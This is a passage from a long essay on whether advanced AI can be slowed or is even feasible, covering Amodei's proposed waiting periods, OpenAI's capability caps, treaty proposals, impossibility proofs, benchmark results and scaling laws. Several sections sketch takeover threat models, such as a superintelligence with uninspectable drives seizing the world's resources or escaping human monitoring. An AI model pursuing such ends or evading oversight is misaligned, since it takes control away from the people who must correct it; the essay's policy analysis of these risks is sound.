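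The waiting period acts as a speed limit because it sets a minimum length for each round of improvement. Suppose developers need 180 days to produce a new generation of models. A 90-day wait makes each round 270 days, 1.5 times as long. If AI assistance later cuts the 180 days to 30, the same wait makes each round 120 days, four times as long as it would otherwise be. However fast the research becomes, a developer can't complete more than about four rounds a year with a 90-day wait, or six with a 60-day wait. The rule would slow developers only a little now and much more if self-improvement took off, which is when Amodei most wants it to constrain them. Some acceleration has already begun, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* cites findings by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as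 fast with AI's help.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days as an experiment, which would still allow up to 26 rounds a year. In September, the mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50 when he needs to stop. After reading Part 2, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have made the lower speed 85 instead of 50. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add up to only 84 days.

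But six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. So Häggström's complaint is much stronger against Anthropic's experiment than against the law Amodei proposes. The six waits would delay progress by at most their combined length, because human researchers and older models could keep working on capabilities during each one. If three generations were enough to reach a dangerous level, the delay would be half as long.

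Others object to who is proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because technology develops where there is money to be made and regulation changes what is profitable. But he doesn't want AI companies to set the pace, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. A slowdown that preserved the current ranking would benefit the leading company. That is a good reason to have legislators write the rules, which Amodei also wants, but it isn't evidence that slowing down is impossible or unwise.

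### Altman and Brockman's adjustable caps

On the day Part 2 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, published in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits could rise as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman say the test at the first threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

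Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Their argument goes further than Amodei's speed limit, which would slow the approach to such a system but not forbid it. They also write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, a commitment that makes sense only if it is possible not to build it.

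They would use mainly perplexity, together with other evaluations, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss that pretraining reduces. A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, which means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.6 gives a perplexity of about 5.

Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, but it has drawbacks as a legal limit. Two models' perplexities can be compared only on the same text, and must be adjusted if the models split it into tokens differently. A model that saw the text in training will also score too well. More seriously, reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer could stay within a perplexity limit while capability rose. Other evaluations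 would be needed to detect this.

They respond to the argument that "someone else will build it" by proposing a shared standard, so that careful developers don't fall behind careless ones. They don't say who would enforce it. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called the caps a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

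### Building the defences first

People could also try to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed this in a 2002 paper on existential risks and returned to it in *Superintelligence*. His principle of differential technological development says that people should hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. This is compatible with his completion conjecture, because the order in which capabilities arrive matters even if they all arrive eventually. A method for making vaccines within weeks is far more useful if it arrives two years before AI can design viruses than two years after.

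Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, turned a similar idea into a programme called d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He wants people to speed up work on technologies that make attacks harder, such as secure software, tools for checking information and systems that clean indoor air. In a January 2025 follow-up, he proposed a stronger measure for emergencies, which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years.

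Defensive work has an advantage over every form of pacing, since a country can do it without anyone else's consent, and it leaves the world better prepared if someone else does build dangerous AI. But it depends on knowing in advance which technologies favour defence, which is difficult in AI itself. Research that gets models to reliably follow instructions makes them safer, but it also makes them more useful and so attracts more investment. Defences against AI-assisted hackers or terrorists may also do nothing against a system far more capable than the people defending themselves.

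### The case for choosing not to build

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022, when many people who feared disaster from AI dismissed the idea of slowing it. She thought they had given up without working out whether it was possible. She argued that people often decline to pursue valuable technologies, and that they don't need a world government to do so. Researchers can refuse to do certain work, and campaigners can try to persuade funders, chip manufacturers and officials. *What if we just didn’t build AGI*, a later forum post written after a 12-week course on AI safety, found that certain circles still took the arrival of AGI as an axiom.

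Grace also questioned whether AI development is an arms race. A country that wins an arms race has the weapon, but the first country to build an AI nobody can control suffers the same disaster as the countries it beat. Whether racing makes sense therefore depends on how likely that disaster is.

Suppose a country values controlling advanced AI at 100, a rival controlling it at 30, nobody building it at 40, and catastrophe at 0. If the country races, it has an even chance of winning, so racing without a catastrophe is worth the average of 100 and 30, which is 65. If it stays out, the rival builds AI alone and in less of a hurry, which lowers the risk of catastrophe.

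| Chance of catastrophe | Race | Stay out while the rival builds | Nobody builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in a race, 10% if the rival builds alone | 52 | 27 | 40 |
| 50% in a race, 30% if the rival builds alone | 32.5 | 21 | 40 |
| 90% in a race, 50% if the rival builds alone | 6.5 | 15 | 40 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the country's choice depends on the risk. At low risk it races and would refuse a treaty. At medium risk it would prefer that nobody built AI, but it races if it can't trust its rival. At high risk it doesn't race even if its rival does. Much of the disagreement about whether AI can be stopped is therefore about how dangerous it is, because governments that expected catastrophe would want to stop.

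A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, models such a race more formally. The New Indian Express describes four outcomes: both sides pause, both race, both want to pause but fear being cheated, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, the sprint stops when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting its chip supply doesn't stop it. A two-player model can't predict what Beijing would do, but this one suggests that sharing evidence about accidents with a rival might stop a sprint that export controls can't.

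In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, no matter who built it. Like Amodei, they say that developers grow these systems rather than design them. Training selects for good performance, and in their view it leaves a system with drives that nobody chose or can inspect. They argue that a superintelligence with such drives would use the world's resources for its own ends. Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence to learn from it.

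Yudkowsky and Soares therefore see the prospect that someone else will build advanced AI as a reason to stop them, rather than a reason to build it yourself. They propose a treaty that would put large collections of AI chips under international monitoring, which governments would enforce by force if necessary. They think rival governments could agree because each would be protecting its own people, much as rivals have cooperated to avoid nuclear war. Their argument holds if their estimate of the risk is right. If the risk is 10%, many governments might reasonably prefer Amodei's plan, and no experiment has yet shown which estimate is closer.

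Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, makes an argument that requires less certainty about doom. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he opposes building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow a program that predicts protein structures, because it is extremely capable but narrow. He would limit the computing power used to train and run models, and impose strict liability on systems that combine all three properties. He argues that a country that built such a system wouldn't gain power, because the system itself would end up holding it. He also expects tools under human control to deliver most of the benefits. Barnett and colleagues would reply, as they might to Drago, that full automation will outcompete any tool that needs a person.

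The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Because the ban has conditions for lifting it, it resembles OpenAI's thresholds more than the word "prohibition" suggests. The main difference is that the Statement requires scientists and the public to be convinced, whereas Altman and Brockman leave open who would judge the safeguards.

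### Why an easy recipe may call for an earlier agreement

People who want a halt can accept that AI is easy to build. If the recipe is short and widely known, secrecy can't contain AI. And if chips become cheaper and methods better, more organisations will be able to build it each year. An agreement should then come early, while only a few companies and countries could break it, and it should also bind countries that can't yet build advanced AI but soon could. Yudkowsky and Soares would even outlaw research into more efficient methods, because this increases the number of possible builders.

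The number of possible builders matters a great deal if a single success would be fatal. Suppose each potential builder has a 99% chance of complying in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all comply is about 95% with 5 builders, 37% with 100, and less than 1% with 500. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered an extreme case in which anyone could make a nuclear explosion by baking sand in a microwave oven. The ease of doing this would not be a reason to allow it, but Bostrom thought that only extraordinary surveillance and policing could then protect civilisation.

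His example also shows why ease of building is a problem for advocates of a halt. The easier AI is to build, the more urgent an agreement becomes, but the agreement would also have to be more intrusive and would be less likely to last. Their case is strongest if the recipe is short but the total cost is high, because chip controls can then contain the danger even though secrecy can't. If the total cost also became low, they would be right about the danger but might have no way to prevent it.

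Amodei's plan can withstand more cheating than a halt can. If a small developer evades a speed limit and builds a model a year behind the frontier, the companies that complied still have better models for defence. A halt provides no such protection unless people keep improving defences while it lasts.

### What a delay costs, and who gains from it

A delay could also do harm. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 30 million more deaths, about 0.4% of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay would then be worth it if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. If AI prevented fewer deaths, or took many years to do so, a smaller reduction in risk would be enough.

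Someone who thinks the risk is 20%, and that a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it, should readily accept the delay, since it would cut the risk by two percentage points. Barnett should refuse it, because he thinks a pause would hardly reduce the risk. They disagree about what researchers would do with the year, and Amodei now thinks he can answer that question.

Delay may also favour less careful builders. If the developers who worry most about safety stop and the others don't, the next frontier model will come from someone who worries less. Amodei makes a positive version of this argument, which he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. Amodei has a stake in this claim, but the mechanism is plausible.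 He also admits that a careful company speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz thinks the added speed isn't worth it if even the best company's precautions are inadequate.

People who want a halt can reply that the objection applies to a company that stops alone, while most of them want rules that bind everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a careful builder is little better than a careless one when neither knows how to control the result. That argument is much weaker if the risk is moderate and good engineering reduces it. A halt that stopped only the careful builders could then be worse than no halt at all.

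A badly designed halt might also make capability jump faster than if nobody had paused. If governments stopped large training runs but let companies keep buying chips, the first developer to resume could train a far larger model than any before it. Restricting the chip supply as well would reduce the jump but require a more powerful authority. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz concedes that any such mechanism would give some group of people a say over humanity's course, and that there are reasons to worry about this. He thinks people should therefore start working out how best to do it.

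## The view that advanced AI is not easy to build

Amodei wants to build advanced AI carefully, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban it, but all three think methods close to present ones could produce it. Other researchers doubt this. A few believe nobody can build advanced AI, because learning to behave like a person is mathematically infeasible. Others accept that it is possible but think that the evolution of human intelligence is poor evidence that building it is easy, or that today's language models lack something essential. If any of them is right, advanced AI could arrive late or never, even if no government tried to restrain it.

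### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with advantages no real engineer has. Ingenia can sample error-free examples of situations and of what people do in them, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The researchers also grant that a program that behaves like a person exists.

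Ingenia's task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find such a program. Let *n* be the number of bits needed to describe a situation, *B* the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ the behaviours that a person might show in situation *s*. Given a way to sample situations and behaviours from a distribution *D*, and a limit *K* on the program's length, Ingenia must find a program *A* that satisfies

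Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

A program that chose at random would score |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|. The margin ε(*n*) above that score can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like in each situation, random choice is right 1% of the time, and Ingenia needs a program that does only slightly better. Ingenia's probability of producing such a program can also be tiny, under the same condition.

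The proof that this is still too hard uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives samples that each consist of a string *x* of *n* bits and a single bit *y*. Either some short, fast program always predicts *y* from *x*, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the computer has to decide which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no efficient method exists. The rest of the proof is by contradiction:

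1. Suppose a method solves AI-by-Learning efficiently, so that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.
2. Give it samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, with *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour.
3. Test the program it finds on fresh samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect predictor must exist, because otherwise no short program could do so. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect predictor, because the method would have found something better than chance.
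5. This solves Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which Hirahara's result rules out. So no efficient method for AI-by-Learning exists.

The number of steps needed to solve an intractable problem grows very quickly with the problem's size. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size *n*, it needs about a thousand when *n* = 10 and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ when *n* = 100. A machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 40,000 years to solve the larger problem.

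Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AGI is not inevitable, because inevitability would require a procedure that is sure to find it in a realistic time. They expect any system that engineers build in the next few decades to be a "decoy", which resembles a person in casual tests but errs in exponentially many situations. They also don't think engineers could get around the theorem by building language, reasoning and perception separately. Efficient methods for building the parts and joining them would add up to an efficient method for building the whole, which the theorem rules out.

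### What the proof assumes about the data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that *D* changes meaning during the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, *D* describes how people behave. In their proof, *D* can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including the artificial ones in Perfect-vs-Chance, and the learning method has to work for all of them. They have proved that no efficient method can learn every such distribution, which is similar to results computer scientists have known since the 1980s. It doesn't follow that human behaviour is one of the distributions that no method can learn efficiently.

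Guerzhoy demonstrates the error by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labelling of photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to classify ImageNet images is intractable, although neural networks learned to do this well in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

Human behaviour has much structure, such as the rules of chess and the grammar of sentences. A learner can exploit this structure if it starts with suitable assumptions, called inductive biases. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) describes a similar gap between theory and practice. Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with only two hidden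 units can fit a given set of examples. Engineers can nevertheless train networks with billions of parameters, because the examples they care about are not the worst possible ones and the fit needn't be perfect.

Defenders of the theorem might reply that human behaviour includes unlearnable parts. People can encrypt a message by hand, for instance, and no learner could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy answers that a learner's failure to predict this isn't interesting, since the defenders would have to find unlearnable behaviour that matters. He admits that he hasn't proved human behaviour learnable and agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

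His objection defeats the proof as it stands. Even if someone repaired the proof, the theorem would be weaker evidence than it seems, because it concerns what happens as situations grow without limit. Computer scientists have proved that no efficient method can play perfect chess on boards of every size, but programs have beaten the best human players on the ordinary board for decades. People can handle only situations of limited complexity, so matching them doesn't require a method that works at every size.

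A team that included van Rooij had already found a similar puzzle in people. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) explains that choosing a rational action is intractable in general, yet people act sensibly every day. They must therefore be solving an easier version of the problem, and a machine might be able to solve that version too.

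### Complex systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend a different impossibility claim, which they first made in a 2022 book. They argue that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in a natural and social environment.

Their main reason is that such systems are non-ergodic, which means that an average over many cases need not match what happens in one case over time. They borrow an example from economics, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.95. They argue that human life is non-ergodic too, so a model's training data never adequately represent the situations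 it will encounter later.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replied to Landgrebe and Smith's book that AGI doesn't require a perfect model of the brain. People act on partial and often mistaken models of the world, and a machine could do the same. He also points out that Landgrebe and Smith offer nothing like the proof that no program can decide whether every other program will halt, and that they show at most that modelling the brain is impractical with current mathematics. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say they don't consider the brain's dynamics uncomputable once known, only that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions. This is close to the practical impossibility Rapaport describes. They also accept that brains are physical and respond well to non-ergodic events. So at least one kind of physical system can handle such events,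 and they haven't shown why it has to be a living one.

### What the evolution of intelligence can tell engineers

People who think advanced AI is feasible often appeal to evolution. Blind natural selection produced human intelligence, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) identify a flaw in this argument. Only intelligent beings can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so whoever asks will find that it evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was.

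Suppose intelligence evolves on either one suitable planet in a thousand or one in 10¹⁸, and the universe is large enough for it to evolve somewhere in both cases. Every observer in either case lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so it seems we can't infer from our own existence which case is ours. If it is the second, evolution may have needed a run of luck that engineers can't count on repeating.

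Philosophers disagree about this reasoning. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should consider their own existence more likely in a universe with more observers. That would favour the first universe by 10¹⁵ to 1 and remove the objection. But the assumption has strange consequences. For example, anyone who gives any chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it. In a LessWrong thread on *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a commenter responds that this example only warns against reasoning carelessly about infinity and doesn't reveal a flaw in the assumption.

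Some evidence remains even without that assumption. Octopuses, crows and elephants are all clever, and their last common ancestor with us resembled a flatworm. The selection effect guarantees that one lineage on our planet led to observers, but octopuses didn't have to be clever for that to happen. If getting from the flatworm to an octopus had required an extraordinary accident, we wouldn't expect similar accidents in several lineages on one planet. Shulman's slides for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give three possible explanations. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, there may be a hard step between animals of this kind and humans, or the unlikely development may have been an unusually extensible nervous system in the common ancestor.

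Shulman and Bostrom also consider timing, using a model that goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter. In this model, evolution has to complete several steps, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they tend to be spread out evenly. With five such steps in 5.5 billion years, the average gap is about 900 million years. Humans evolved from early apes in roughly 25 million years, and the chance of a gap that short is 1 − (1 − 25/5,500)⁵, or about 2%. So the development from ape to human probably didn't include an extremely unlikely step, unless much earlier animals could have taken the same step but didn't for a long time.

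Even if human intelligence was not a freak accident, that doesn't show engineers how to find a design or how much computing power the search will take. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, so the inherited design is shorter than many computer programs. But evolution took billions of years to find it, and repeating that search by brute force would need far more computing power than anyone has. Human intelligence is therefore better evidence that a design can be short than that one is easy to find.

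### Whether present methods lack something

Many AI researchers think machines could match human intelligence, but not with the methods companies now use. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and later left Meta to found a company with a different approach. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

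LeCun argues that text contains too little of what people know about the physical world. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second, which adds up to about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is roughly the size of a large language model's training data, and far more than anyone could read in a lifetime. The comparison probably overstates the importance of vision, because successive images are highly repetitive and people born blind also become intelligent. LeCun wants machines to learn and plan with world models, which predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form instead of predicting every word or pixel.

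He has also argued that errors accumulate when a model generates one token at a time. If each token has a 0.1% chance of making the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never does. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Models trained by reinforcement learning often correct their earlier errors, which is one reason they can now complete long tasks.

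Many other researchers shared LeCun's view in early 2025. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its report *Future of AI Research* (2025), and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone who expected AGI to come from current methods plus one new idea could have given the same answer, so the result doesn't show that respondents thought AGI itself was unlikely. LeCun's own company is also trying to build advanced AI, so if he is right, that may affect when advanced AI is built more than whether it is built.

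In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption across the economy. Electric motors didn't make factories much more productive for decades, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also think AI can learn some abilities only by acting in the real world, where experiments take time and failures can hurt people.

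Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much stronger about how soon AI will transform society than about how soon someone will build it. If they are right, forecasts of sudden economic change are probably wrong, but capable models could still be easy to build. They themselves oppose attempts to stop the spread of AI, partly because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread. Slow adoption also offers little protection against a developer that uses a new model in its own research, because the developer doesn't need a hospital or regulator to agree.

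### Tests designed to expose the gap

The claim that present methods lack something is easier to assess when sceptics name what is missing and someone can test for it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designed ARC-AGI-3 to test whether a system can learn in an unfamiliar environment. The system plays small games without instructions and must work out by experiment what its actions do and what counts as winning. Humans can solve every game. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July (*Claude Opus 5*) and 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

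The September score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that passes the state of the game to a model and carries out its moves. On the same day the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working context. So at least part of what the model seemed to lack was a better way to keep track of its experience, which engineers could supply with ordinary software.

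Scores rose similarly on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The first score was on the original 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections could account for part of the increase, but hardly most of it.

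Landgrebe and Smith distrust evidence of this kind. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found that some frontier models could reproduce solutions from memory. A test that rejects correct programs makes a model look worse than it is, while memorised solutions make it look better. Leading models initially scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, which uses some private code. Similar models scored more than 70% on the older test, but the new tasks were also longer and harder.

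Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty tests don't prove that AGI is impossible. They predict that tests with new, unpublished material will show that machines can't handle what wasn't in their training. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to such a test, because the foundation keeps the environments it uses for verified scores private. Those scores rose steeply. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a small game with fixed rules is nothing like the open world. Developers may also have trained their models on many similar games, which would raise scores without making the models equally good at learning everything else.

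The results refute claims that systems built on language models cannot learn an unfamiliar game or solve very hard mathematics problems. They also weaken the AAAI survey as evidence, since its respondents answered more than a year before most of these gains. But both tests have definite goals and answers that a program can check, whereas a scientist or manager often has to decide what the goal should be and may not learn for months whether the decision was right. The scores also don't measure how much developers spent to achieve them, so AI could pass every such test and still be too expensive for most organisations to build.

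### Inevitability as a belief about history

Another response treats inevitability as a story people tell about technology. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent debates about AI's future are mainly philosophical disagreements about technological change, not material disagreements about the technology. They contrast transformationalists, who think continued AI development is bound to change society profoundly, with a more varied group of sceptics. In their account, the two camps disagree about whether intelligence can be non-biological, what period predictions should cover, and what path technology will follow. Fisher and Severini think the transformationalists have the heavier burden of proof.

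Fisher and Severini's account fits some of the dispute. Someone thinking about the next five years and someone thinking about the next two hundred can disagree about whether AGI is coming without disagreeing about any fact. The account fits the technical question less well. Whether a machine can be conscious may be a philosophical question, but people can test whether it can learn an unfamiliar game, and the ARC-AGI-3 results should have changed some minds. Fisher and Severini also focus mainly on whether AGI would transform society, but people could build AGI without it changing society much.

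The origins of a belief do not determine whether it is true. Investors may believe advanced AI is inevitable because the idea flatters them, and developers may repeat it because it attracts money, but these motives do not make advanced AI harder to build. The belief may even make it easier. Fisher and Severini observe that belief in a transformative AI creates competitive pressure to be first. Investors who believe in it pay for the chips, salaries and failed experiments that advanced AI requires. If they stopped believing, the methods would be just as simple, but fewer developers could afford to use them.

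## What scaling and better algorithms show about the difficulty of progress

A developer can improve a model by using more computation to train it or by finding methods that need less. Researchers have measured how much each approach helps, and their results help explain why AI companies are so confident of progress but need ever more money to achieve it.

### A formula for the returns to compute

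In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data or compute. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out how best to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

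*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

- *L* is the loss, which falls as the model predicts text better.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* = 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next.
- *A*/*N*^0.34, with *A* = 406.4, is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
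- *B*/*D*^0.28, with *B* = 410.7, is the extra loss that comes from training on a limited amount of text.

Developers can reduce only the last two terms, which together make up the reducible loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on only 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the formula, the smaller size adds about 0.03 to the loss and the extra text removes about 0.09, so the loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94. Although the drop in loss is small, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam covering many academic subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

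The formula also tells a developer how much a larger budget will achieve. Training compute is roughly *C* = 6*ND*, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. The best compromise follows in three steps:

1. Replace *D* with *C*/(6*N*), so that the loss depends only on *N*, and find the size at which a slightly larger model would neither help nor hurt. There, 0.34*A*/*N*^0.34 = 0.28*B*/*D*^0.28.
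2. Solve for *N* and *D*. The best *N* grows in proportion to *C*^0.45, where 0.45 is 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), and the best *D* grows in proportion to *C*^0.55.
3. Put these back into the formula. The size term shrinks as *C*^(−0.45 × 0.34) and the data term as *C*^(−0.55 × 0.28). Without rounding, both exponents equal −(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or about −0.154, so the whole reducible loss is proportional to *C*^−0.154.

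Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute, since 2^(1/0.154) ≈ 90. Halving it again takes about 8,000 times the original compute, and a third halving takes about 700,000 times.

These numbers were somewhat too pessimistic. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, then fitted the same formula again. (Three of the four researchers later founded Mechanize.) They found that the original team's fitting program had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and that rounding the exponents had made the fit even worse. The new exponents, 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for data, give a compute exponent of about 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90.

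The refit also raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82. This puts Chinchilla about 0.16 above the floor instead of about 0.25, so researchers are less sure how much improvement remains than how quickly it comes. The form of the equation isn't settled either. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that fits a large collection of training runs more closely.

More compute is useful only with more text to train on. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, two halvings would take about 60 trillion tokens on the refit and 200 trillion on the original fit. The formula assumes that developers can find that much fresh text of similar quality. It also assumes that they want the lowest loss for their training budget, which is often untrue. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers train some small models on far more text than would minimize loss for the training budget,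 because small models are cheaper to run. The loss of these models falls more slowly with training compute than the calculation above implies.

### Why falling returns can still be worth buying

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks these returns are very poor. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, he observes that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as the one before. In most areas of life, people who put in 70 times the resources would expect more than a perceptible improvement. He also examines a chart OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The chart shows accuracy in a mathematics competition rising in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Computer scientists usually take exponential growth in the resources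 a method needs as a sign that it is brute force.

Ord calculates from Kaplan's results that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. This is much more than the factor of 90 for halving only the reducible loss, because he includes the part that no model could remove. If text is partly unpredictable, it seems unfair to count that part against the method. But even a factor of 50 is a large increase in compute, so his complaint still has some force when only the reducible loss is measured.

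Loss is a poor measure of ability because most tokens are easy to predict, and only a few depend on following an argument or getting a calculation right. Suppose one token in a thousand is difficult, and a new model gives those tokens a probability of 90% where the old model gave them 1%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average loss falls by only 0.0045. Someone looking at the average would hardly notice that the model had learned something difficult and useful.

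The GPT models fit this account. Under Hoffmann's formula, 70 times the compute cuts the reducible loss by a little under half, and users saw a large difference between each model and the next. Ord accepts that AI's effects in the world may grow much faster than its technical scores. He thinks the scaling laws excited people like Amodei because there was so much room to spend more. A large company could afford even training runs thousands of times larger than any before, and the reward might be most of the world's paid work.

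This answer makes scaling look more worthwhile but less predictable. A developer can use the formula to forecast average loss, but not to predict which abilities the next 70-fold increase will bring.

### How researchers measure better algorithms

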